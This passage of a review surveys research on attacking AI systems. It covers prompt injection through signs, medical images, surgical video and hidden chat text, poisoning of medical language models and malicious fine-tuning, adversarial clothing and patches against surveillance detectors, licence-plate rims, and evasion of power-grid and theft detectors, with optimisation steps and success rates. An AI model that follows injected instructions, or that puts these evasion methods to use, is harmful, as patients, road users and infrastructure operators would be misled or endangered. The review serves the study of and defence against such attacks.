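The paper's introduction gives a tracking rate of 95.5%, but the highest tracking rate in its detailed results is 92.5%. On images that the search had not used, GPT-4o's rates hardly changed, while InternVL's tracking rate fell to 66.5%.

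InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that answer by only about 25 percentage points, compared with 76 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, a model that improves at reading could become easier to attack this way.

The paper calls the attack "command hijacking", a name that fits the driving task best. The tracking and landing tasks used false statements rather than commands. In the tracking task, the text labelled a civilian car as a police car, and in the landing task a sign described the dangerous roof as safe. A human pilot might have believed these statements too.

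Most of these tests used stored or simulated images, but the team also ran the landing task as a simulated flight in which the model's choice determined where the drone went. The drone always landed on the clear roof when the sign was absent, but landed on the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs with the sign. The attack therefore succeeded at the system level, though only in simulation and with the same flight path each time.

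The physical test used a small robotic car with another robotic vehicle blocking its way. The researchers put printed signs either on the obstacle or beside it. GPT-4o chose to go ahead 87.8% of the time with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle, 42.1% with it beside the obstacle and 17.4% without a sign. In one answer, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

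These rates seem to count the models' decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The comparison photographs had no sign, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect a sign with harmless text would have produced.

The team did not test a production vehicle or a model trained specifically for driving. A real car might have a separate system that brakes for obstacles regardless of the language model's output. Such a system would probably have stopped the robotic car from hitting the vehicle in front, but it would not prevent a wrong turn onto a clear road.

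For comparison, the researchers tried a conventional adversarial patch on the landing task, using a third model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch that covered 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one that covered 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but readable text seems to need much less space.

Burbano and colleagues propose, but did not test, filters for text in images, training models to resist deceptive signs, and certified defences adapted from work on adversarial patches. They also point out that a car can't require proof of identity from everyone who holds up a sign, because it may need to obey a stranger on a public road.

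### Hidden instructions in cancer images

An attacker who can edit a medical image can also add text to it. Unlike the pixel attacks on diagnostic classifiers, this requires no calculation and no knowledge of the model.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested vision language models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers or other malignant lesions that were easy to see. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of skin, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it.

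| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The paper's "attack success rate" is roughly the difference between the two columns, so GPT-4o's rate of 67% means that the share of lesions it missed rose by about 67 percentage points under attack.

Instructions in small or faint letters worked about as well as large, clear ones against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions when the instruction was faint, fewer than it missed without an attack, so the faint instruction probably had no effect on that model.

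The team tried three protections: telling the model to behave ethically, using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the answer, and doing both. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for a hospital.

Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of lesions that doctors considered highly suspicious, so none was ready to make this diagnosis alone. The digital signatures proposed for scanners would reveal text added to an image but would not protect the prompt. Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension could alter it.

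### A repeat on surgical video

Some of the same researchers took part in a study of newer models, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 video clips and eight kinds of task, such as detecting bleeding or a surgical sponge. The researchers put false information in the prompt or displayed it in the video. The table gives average accuracy.

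| Model | No attack | False text in prompt | Brief text at start of video | Text throughout video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and occasionally warned that text in the video looked inconsistent. It was still wrong half the time when the text stayed on screen.

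The attack could also create false alarms. When text wrongly reported bleeding, Qwen's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Text that looked like ordinary information from the surgical equipment was less effective against most of the models, but it caused errors in o4-mini-high as often as an obvious label did.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step about the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering. Under attack, this raised Qwen's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 42% to 67%, but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. With only ten clips, these changes are uncertain, but step-by-step reasoning isn't a dependable defence.

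The models' intermediate answers also got worse under attack, which the researchers take as evidence that the text disrupts perception rather than just the final decision. That conclusion is too strong, because a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model may have relied on the false text first and then generated steps to match. With the robotic car, GPT-4o described the danger correctly and still made the wrong choice.

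### Dangerous medical advice

Patients may also ask a language model for advice without sending an image. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three smaller commercial models. Half of the conversations included an attack, and the rest were controls. In one of the 12 scenarios, a pregnant patient asked for help with nausea, and the attacker tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

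The attack added hidden text to the patient's third message. For less dangerous advice, the text used details of the patient's case to make the recommendation seem reasonable. For most of the more dangerous advice, it included invented research or treatment guidelines.

| Model | Harmful advice under attack | Still recommended two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
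| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while only 4 of the 108 controls produced the harmful advice. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times.

The paper also reports success in 33 of 36 conversations in the most dangerous category and 42 of 45 in the next. These figures appear to be swapped, because the most dangerous category has five scenarios, or 45 conversations, and the next has four, or 36. If so, the success rate for the most dangerous advice is 93.3%, not the 91.7% given in the abstract.

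In October 2025, the team tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. Five attempts are too few to establish a precise rate, but the result is strong evidence that the problem wasn't limited to small models.

This attack requires malicious code in the patient's browser, and that code could probably rewrite the answer on the screen without fooling the model. Prompt injection would be more useful to an attacker who can only plant text in a document that the model retrieves. Lee and colleagues mention this route but did not test it or any defences. They argue that developers should concentrate on stopping the hidden text from reaching the model, because the resulting advice can look normal.

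The newest models in these tests date from 2025. Their rates may not apply to later models, and the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a new version can differ.

### Poisoned training text

Prompt injection affects the conversations an attacker can reach, but poisoned training text can affect everyone who uses the model. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and nobody checks most of the medical claims on those pages.

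Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical articles to The Pile, a widely used training collection. Corrupting 0.001% of the data, or ten tokens in every million, was enough to make the trained models more harmful. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reproduces a press report that over 7% of answers were harmful at the same level of poisoning. The figures may come from different experiments.

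The same press report quotes an estimate that poisoning the training data of LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 in total. The false text could be invisible to people who visit the web pages containing it. NYU Langone, where the research took place, says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the quoted estimate is for a hypothetical attack on LLaMA 2.

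The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, probably because these tests ask few questions about any one topic. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern a poisoned topic and the model gets one more of them wrong, its overall score falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

As a defence, the team compared the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, so nearly one in five flagged passages was harmless. As with fake mammograms, a larger share of the warnings would be false in ordinary use, where harmful answers are probably rarer. The check is still valuable because it examines the answer itself, whether the error came from poisoned data, a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake. It doesn't work for claims about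 anything missing from the database.

An attacker with access to a trained model can insert false medical facts by changing its weights, without poisoning its original training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported in 2024 that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could do this while leaving its performance on other biomedical tasks intact.

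### Malicious prompts and fine-tuning

Many medical tools are general models that another company has adapted, either by writing a prompt that users never see or by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that company is malicious. They tried to make models advise against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs and order unnecessary scans. They used 1,000 summaries of hospital notes for fine-tuning and another 200 for testing.

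The table shows how often four of the models recommended the vaccine and the drug combination.

| Model | Vaccine: normal, malicious prompt, malicious fine-tuning | Drug combination: normal, malicious prompt, malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88%, 6%, 20% | 1%, 61%, 60% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 100%, 4%, 2% | 0.5%, 81%, 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5%, 2.5%, 13% | 3%, 86%, 95% |
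| PMC-Llama 13B | 36%, 12%, 2% | 2.5%, 11%, 74% |

PMC-Llama, a medical model, rarely prescribed the drug combination when the prompt told it to. Yang and colleagues found that this was because the model was bad at following instructions, and that fine-tuning overcame the problem.

Newer models were not consistently safer, and Llama 3.3 was easier to attack than the Llama 2 models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned data. Yang's team saw little difference between small and large versions of Llama 2, so the effect of size may depend on the task.

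Yang's poisoned fine-tuning reversed most answers, while Alber's attack made only a few more answers harmful. But Yang's main results come from models fine-tuned entirely on malicious examples, and the effect weakened as the share of those examples fell. A tiny amount of poisoned data can make a model somewhat less safe, but controlling its answers on a topic seems to take much more.

General tests again did little to reveal the attack. On one of them, PubMedQA, GPT-4o scored 61.2% after malicious fine-tuning on the drug task and 67.7% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. The drop is noticeable, but clean fine-tuning on the other two tasks gave 64.3% and 61.6%, so a hospital that saw only the 61.2% would have no reason to suspect an attack.

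The researchers tried two defences:

- They used GPT-4o to paraphrase each input. For GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points for malicious prompts and 43 for fine-tuning. For Llama 3.3, the reductions were only 6 and 17 points.
- Poisoned fine-tuning tended to produce larger weights, so they shrank the largest ones. In the best case, attacks that made Llama 3.3 recommend unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%. Using weight size to detect an attack is difficult without a clean copy for comparison.

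When an adaptive attacker also fine-tuned the model on paraphrased inputs, the paraphrasing defence reduced the attack's success by only about 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama 3.3.

Yang and colleagues recommend making every prompt visible to users and accepting fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. A hospital could also test the model on its own set of vaccine and drug-combination cases before and after each update. A fall in vaccine recommendations from 88% to 20% would show up in a few dozen cases. This test would miss a backdoor unless one of the cases happened to contain its trigger.

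## Cameras that watch public places

Cities use cameras to detect people, count crowds and read number plates. Most attacks on these cameras leave a picture that a guard could still interpret correctly, whereas forged tumours in medical scans misled doctors as well as software.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 94 physical attacks and found no standard benchmark for comparing them. Success rates from different studies therefore can't be ranked directly.

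### How a patch hides a person

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed square, about 40 cm wide, for a person to hold in front of the body. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv2. It divides a picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box gets an objectness score, the probability that it contains any object, and a score for each class, such as "person".

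A surveillance system ignores boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and three boxes around one person score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The patch has to bring both of the first two below 0.4, because either one would reveal the person. The attack therefore minimises the highest score:

loss = highest objectness score + α × unprintable colours + β × roughness

The last two terms favour colours that a printer can reproduce and smooth transitions between them. The search works as follows:

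1. Run the detector on photographs of pedestrians to find the people.
2. Paste the patch onto each person, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise.
3. Run the detector again and calculate the loss.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the patch, and repeat.

With the patch pasted into test photographs, the detector found only 26.5% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.1%, so the pattern matters much more than the area it covers. With a patch designed to lower the "person" score instead of the objectness score, it found 77.6%. Patches of this kind tended to make the detector report something else, in one case a teddy bear.

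Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it generally hid them from the detector if they held it in the right place, but the paper gives no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

Some patches work without being on the person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can hide every object in the picture, wherever in the picture the patch is placed, although Guesmi and colleagues note that its designers did not test it physically.

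### From cardboard to clothing

Cardboard stays flat, but a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people in a shirt with a printed checkerboard and tracked its corners from frame to frame. From these they calculated how far the fabric shifts each point of the pattern in one direction:

shift at (x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + sum over i of cᵢ · rᵢ² log rᵢ

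Here rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The first three terms move or stretch the whole pattern evenly, and the sum bends it. The team fitted the numbers a and c to the videos and optimised the pattern over many such deformations, much as Athalye and colleagues had optimised over changes in viewpoint.

They then filmed people walking in the printed shirts. The table shows the share of frames in which each pattern succeeded.

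| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 18% | 14% |
| New method without wrinkles | 37% | 26% |
| New method with wrinkles | 57% | 47% |

Each pattern was designed for the detector it faced. In digital tests, patterns designed for one detector succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time against the other. In physical tests against YOLOv2, the shirt worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place but only 32% when the wearer sat, which hid part of the pattern.

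The shirt worked well up to about 4 m from the camera and 20° to the side. Its success fell sharply at 30°, and beyond 7 m the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports best success rates of 100% at 2 m and 99% at 3 m against YOLOv2. These distances are short for a camera on a street pole.

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) addressed the problem of camera angle by covering whole garments with a repeating pattern, so that some of it always faces the camera. The clothing fooled detectors nearly every time from the front and back, but less often from the side, where the camera sees less fabric.

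Detection thresholds also affect these rates. Xu and colleagues used 0.7, while Thys and colleagues used 0.4. A pattern that lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.6 would succeed in the first study and fail in the second.

### Tests on newer detectors

*VFACamou* (2026) compares a new camouflage pattern with older ones on eight detectors. The table gives success rates for four of them from one set of tests.

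| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 2.7% | 3.8% | 47.8% | 0.1% |
| 2022 all-over texture | 12.1% | 12.1% | 39.4% | 12.2% |
| VFACamou | 93.0% | 40.3% | 66.1% | 56.3% |

The 2019 patch is almost useless against YOLOv9 but works surprisingly well against YOLOv8, so newer detectors are not consistently harder to fool. VFACamou's printed textures were designed using Faster R-CNN, so its 93% against that detector may be close to its best case.

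Clothing can also fool person detectors that use thermal cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested adversarial clothing against YOLOv9, and it succeeded 80.1% of the time indoors and 76.9% outdoors. Clothing with a random pattern succeeded 26.5% and 23.0% of the time, and ordinary clothes 7.1% and 8.4%. About a quarter of the attack's success could therefore come from wearing clothing with any unusual thermal pattern.

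### Several frames, cameras and sensors

A guard needs to detect an intruder only once, just as some cars need to detect a sign only once to remember it. If clothing hides its wearer in 80% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the T-shirt, which hides its wearer in 57% of frames, the chance is about 0.4%.

Raising an alarm after every detection would probably produce too many false alarms. If the system waits for three detections in ten frames, a person whose clothing evades detection in 80% of frames triggers it only about 32% of the time. In practice, misses also tend to come in runs, as they do with road signs, which helps the attacker further.

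Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed shirts, trousers and hats to evade detection throughout a walking video instead of frame by frame. They report that the printed clothes reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors. Defences that combine frames therefore need testing against such clothing.

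A second camera at right angles to the first should help, because it would see the wearer's side when the first sees the front. The 2022 clothing was weakest from the side, though its designers tested only single views, not a system that combines cameras.

Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one forces the attacker to fool both. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing with hidden patches that appear within 50 seconds of heating. In example scenes from rooms, shopping malls and streets, the detectors missed the wearer but found people nearby.

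*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) attacked detectors that combine visible and thermal images. A clothing pattern designed against a version of YOLOv11 succeeded 98.4% of the time against that detector and 38.2% to 87.0% of the time against seven others. Operators may therefore gain some protection by keeping their detector's design secret, but the amount varies widely.

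### Counting crowds

In a dense crowd, people overlap too much for a detector to put a box around each one. Counting models instead produce a density map, which estimates the number of people in each small area, and add up the estimates. If an adversarial patch adds 300 nonexistent people to one corner of the map, the model counts a crowd of 200 as 500, even if the rest of the map is right.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, designed patches to push a crowd-counting model's density map towards ten times the true density. The table shows the average error, in people per picture, when the attacker had full access to the model. The last column shows the error under the larger patch after the team retrained each model with their defence.

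| Model | No patch | Patch covers 0.07% | Patch covers 5.06% | 5.06%, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 | 113 | 464 | 342 |
| DA-Net | 72 | 102 | 250 | 200 |
| MCNN | 110 | 230 | 432 | 375 |
| CAN | 62 | 303 | 410 | 382 |
| CMTL | 101 | 185 | 403 | 363 |

The paper also reports large errors for CSRNet and CAN in its black-box tests, but the team had used both models, along with DA-Net, to design the patch. The errors of MCNN and CMTL, the only real black-box targets, rose much less under the larger patch, to 164 and 170.

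The researchers also put a printed patch in a shopping mall to raise the models' crowd counts. Three models greatly overestimated the crowd, by up to 983% of their normal count, but MCNN's count fell to zero and CMTL's fell by 77%. Wu and colleagues blame physical conditions such as lighting and call this part of their evaluation somewhat weak.

The direction of the error matters for safety. An overestimate would more likely make staff close an entrance unnecessarily than cause the stampedes that Wu and colleagues warn of. An underestimate could hide dangerous crowding, and one occurred by accident in the mall.

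Their defence, randomised ablation, keeps a few randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest. If none of the kept pixels is in the patch, the model receives exactly the same input as it would without an attack. The chance of this is

C(d − n, k) / C(d, k)

where d is the number of pixels in the picture, n is the number in the patch, k is the number kept, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Keeping 45 pixels, the team calculates a chance of 97.5% for the smallest patch and 18.3% for the largest. The second figure seems too high, because a patch that covers 5.06% of the picture would avoid all 45 pixels only about 10% of the time.

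The theorem guarantees this probability but does not limit the counting error, which could be any size if even one kept pixel falls in the patch. The paper also describes the blanking as part of training. If the retrained models were then tested on complete pictures, the theorem would not apply to the errors in the table.

As an ordinary defence, it did slightly better than adversarial training, with an MCNN error of 375 under the largest patch compared with 398. *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting* (2021) later reported much stronger attacks. It also explains that certified defences for classifiers don't carry over directly because they rely on class labels, which a count doesn't have.

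### Reading number plates

A license plate reader first finds the plate in the picture and then reads its characters. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) list six earlier attacks, three of which require altering the picture after the camera takes it. Digital attacks in their comparison prevented a correct reading 85% to 97% of the time, but a driver usually can't edit the camera's files.

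A driver can try to fool plate-reading software by changing what surrounds the license plate. *GRAPHITE* (2020) tested printed stickers for plate holders on two expired plates. The attack succeeded in 82.5% of pictures of a Washington plate, which the software always read correctly without the sticker. It succeeded in 67.5% of pictures of a Michigan plate, but the software also misread 17.5% of pictures of that plate without the sticker.

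Kalidasu and Ganapathy mounted a printed poster behind a car's license plate so that a patterned rim showed around the plate without covering any text. They had full access to fast-alpr, an open-source license plate reader, and designed the rim for one car and one plate. They tested it in sunlight, at dusk and at night, from many distances and angles.

The rim reduced correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sunlight, but at night with a camera flash it made the plate reader more accurate. The plate reflected the flash brightly, and the rim, which was meant to draw the detector's box outwards, probably helped the software find the plate. A second rim was meant to make the plate reader report a chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters. It succeeded 13.8% of the time.

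The comparison pictures had no rim, so some of the effect may come from the presence of a large printed rim rather than its pattern. In digital tests, rims from weaker versions of the method still reduced correct readings by roughly 45%, compared with 72.5% for the full version. Testing a plain rim of the same size would have shown how much the pattern contributed.

The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not try it on commercial readers, to avoid enabling real harm. They suggest defending against it by compressing and resharpening pictures, limiting unusually strong signals inside the network, or looking for unnatural patterns, but they did not test these methods.

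### Covers, frames and the law

A person can still read a plate with an adversarial rim, whereas a tinted or folding cover needs no machine learning and blocks the view for police officers as well as cameras.

The documented case from Florida involved ordinary obstruction of a license plate. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Police stop driver in Altamonte Springs for using remote-controlled license plate cover* (2026), officers stopped a car in January 2026 and found a plate cover that the driver could operate with a button. They seized the device and issued a criminal citation.

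Florida recently increased the penalty for obscuring a license plate. An earlier version of the law, given in FindLaw's *Florida Statutes Title XXIII. Motor Vehicles § 320.061* (2025), treated it as a noncriminal traffic infraction. WOGX's *New Florida license plate law* reports that a knowing violation is now a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $500 and up to 60 days in jail.

Both versions cover interference with a plate's "detectability" or with "the ability to record" its details. That wording could plausibly apply to a rim that leaves the plate readable to people but not to software, although a court would have to decide. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal in Texas because it lies entirely outside the plate and covers no text. If they are right, operators there can't rely on the law to stop such attacks.

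A broad rule could also penalize drivers who aren't trying to hide their plates. FPCA's *Navigating Floridas License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025), an article on a police chiefs' website, warns officers about wrongly citing or arresting people for decorative frames, which car dealers often fit without asking the buyer. FOX 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law* describes a state memo that allows a frame to cover some of the lettering at the edges if the plate number and registration decal remain visible.

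### Evasion or protection

Police see hiding a license plate as a way to escape responsibility. WOKV's *Drivers face charges under updated Florida law banning obscured plates* says people often use devices that hide plates to avoid tolls, red-light cameras or detection by police. Thys and colleagues raise a similar concern about their patch, which an intruder could use to get past a building's cameras.

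Opponents of surveillance object to the record the cameras create. In *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), Ban the Cams points out that each scan stores a plate number, time, location and direction of travel, and that together these show where a car has been. The group argues that Florida's law against obscuring plates is about "protecting the integrity of the surveillance system", while state officials say it is about safety and hit-and-run drivers.

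The same objection could apply to software that follows people on foot. But a license plate exists to identify a car, and drivers must by law keep it readable, whereas the Florida statute has no such requirement for clothing.

The experiments can't settle this dispute, because a pattern works equally well for a burglar and for someone who doesn't want to be tracked. They do suggest that clothing gives limited privacy, because the camera still records the wearer and anyone who watches the video later can see them. The clothing may also put the wearer in danger, since cars use similar detectors to avoid pedestrians, and a T-shirt pattern has caused collisions in driving simulations.

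## Power grids, water systems and in-vehicle networks

Researchers have built machine-learning models that forecast electricity demand, detect false readings in power and water systems, and look for malicious messages on in-car networks. An attacker who edits these data must keep the numbers consistent with physical laws or the rules of a protocol, a restriction that does not apply to someone who wears patterned clothing to fool a camera. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 studies, warns that a successful attack can also do physical damage.

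### A tank with a false reading

A tank with an area of 10 square metres receives 2 cubic metres of water an hour and loses 1, so its level must rise by 0.1 metres an hour.

Suppose an attacker opens a valve and the inflow increases to 4 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by 0.3 metres an hour. If the attacker falsifies only the level gauge, so that it still reports a rise of 0.1, its reading doesn't match those of the flow meters, which reveals the attack. If the attacker also makes the inflow meter report 2, all three readings agree again. A second meter further up the supply pipe would still reveal the attack.

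Real meters are slightly inaccurate, so the check has to tolerate small mismatches. If it tolerates 0.02 metres an hour, an attacker who controls only the level gauge can hide that much extra rise every hour, or almost half a metre in a day.

### Constrained evasion

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, added such restrictions to the usual evasion problem. Write m for all the readings, C for the sensors that the attacker controls and U for the rest. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

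maximise L(f(m + δ), y) subject to Φδ_C = 0 and δ_U = 0

Here f is the detector, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. Each row of the matrix Φ describes one physical balance between the controlled readings. The tank has one balance:

δ(inflow) − δ(outflow) − 10 × δ(rise) = 0

The attacker above changed the inflow reading by −2 and the rise by −0.2, and the balance still holds because −2 − 0 + 2 = 0. An attacker who controls only the level gauge cannot change its reading without breaking the balance.

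To find δ, the attacker calculates the gradient, follows it for the readings that can change freely, and works out the others from the balances. Some rules are limits instead of equations. For example, the flow in a branch can't exceed the flow in the pipe that feeds it. In that case, the search moves freely until it would break a limit, then continues along that limit.

The detector also uses readings that the attacker can't see. Li and colleagues therefore take many plausible sets of those readings from past data and look for one perturbation that works with most of them.

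### False data in a power grid

A control room can't measure everything about a power grid directly, so software uses the available meter readings to estimate the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each junction. In the simplest model, the readings z equal Hx plus noise, where x is the state and H is a known matrix. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

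In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker who knows H can get past this check by adding Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the state. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before, so the operator gets a false picture of the grid and no alarm. Other researchers then trained neural networks to recognise these injections.

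Li and colleagues attacked one such network, using a simulated grid with 39 junctions and current readings from 46 lines. The detector was 98.3% accurate on ordinary test data. The attacker started with false data that satisfied the residual check, then added a second perturbation that also satisfied it. The table shows how much of the false data the detector still caught.

| What the attacker knew | 10 sensors controlled | 13 sensors | 15 sensors |
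|---|---|---|---|
| Model and all readings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model, but only the controlled readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| All readings, but not the model | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% |
| Only the controlled readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

The attacker in the last row knew the least but did better than the one who could see every reading, probably because the search stops as soon as a perturbation fools the attacker's own substitute model. A perturbation that has to work with many possible sets of readings must move further from the detector's boundary, so it transfers better.

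Controlling more sensors did not reliably help the attacker. Li and colleagues attribute this to the additional balances, but an attacker can leave an extra sensor's readings unchanged, so the cause may be their search method. Defenders would be unwise to treat this result as a protection.

The attacker must also keep the false data harmful. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that perturbations like those used on images may fail in power systems because they must satisfy physical constraints, evade the detector and preserve the effect of the original attack. If an attacker makes the false data look normal by shrinking them almost to nothing, the attack does little harm.

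Newer attacks need less information. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that learns approximate physical relationships from some sensors' past readings, without the grid's matrix or access to its detectors. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) uses local readings and a detector's past outputs, without live queries. If these methods work on real grids, keeping the layout secret will offer less protection than the 2009 attack suggested.

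### Stealing electricity

A household electricity meter often has no second reading to contradict it. A thief who controls the meter wants it to report as little consumption as possible without triggering the utility's detector. Three of the *ConAML* researchers studied this problem (Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *SearchFromFree*):

minimise a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₈ subject to f(a) = "normal" and every aₜ ≥ 0

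The 48 values are a day's half-hourly readings. The search starts with readings close to zero, which would make the day's electricity almost free, and changes them until the thief's substitute model classifies them as normal. Unlike in an image attack, the false readings don't need to resemble the real ones.

The data came from more than 5,000 Irish customers in 2009 and 2010. The team had no records of real thefts, so they simulated theft by altering normal records, such as by scaling down a whole day's readings or reporting zero for part of the day. The table compares accuracy on ordinary test data with the approximate share of adversarial readings that the detectors caught.

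| Detector | Accuracy before the attack | Caught, white-box | Caught, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 86.9% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Recurrent network | 97.5% | About 0% | About 20% |
| Convolutional network | 93.5% | About 0% | About 30% |

A thief without these methods could scale down the true readings, but had to pay for over 20 kWh a day to succeed more than 65% of the time. Normal use averaged 32 kWh a day. The black-box attacker's data came from the same set of households as the utility's, which probably made the attack transfer better. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020) extended the work to single-step as well as iterative attacks.

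A meter at the neighbourhood transformer could provide the missing check, but it would work better against many thieves than against one. If 100 homes use 32 kWh each and one reports only 2, the reported total falls short by 30 kWh out of 3,200, or about 1%, which normal losses in the wires could hide.

### Changing the weather forecast

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, changed only the temperatures that a demand forecaster receives from an online weather service. They changed these by at most a few degrees and did not alter any grid data.

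The attacker either trains a substitute forecaster or queries the real one. In the second case, the attacker raises and lowers a temperature T by a small amount d and estimates the slope:

slope = [forecast(T + d) − forecast(T − d)] / 2d

If raising a temperature by one degree lowers the forecast by 60 MW and reducing it by one degree raises the forecast by 40 MW, the average slope is −50 MW per degree. The attacker then shifts each temperature in the direction that moves the forecast as desired.

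The tests used Swiss electricity demand data from 2015 to 2017. The table gives the average percentage error when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4 °F (about 2.2 °C).

| Forecaster | No attack | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

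The substitute was trained on the same data as the target, so those results are close to the best case for an attacker who can't make queries.

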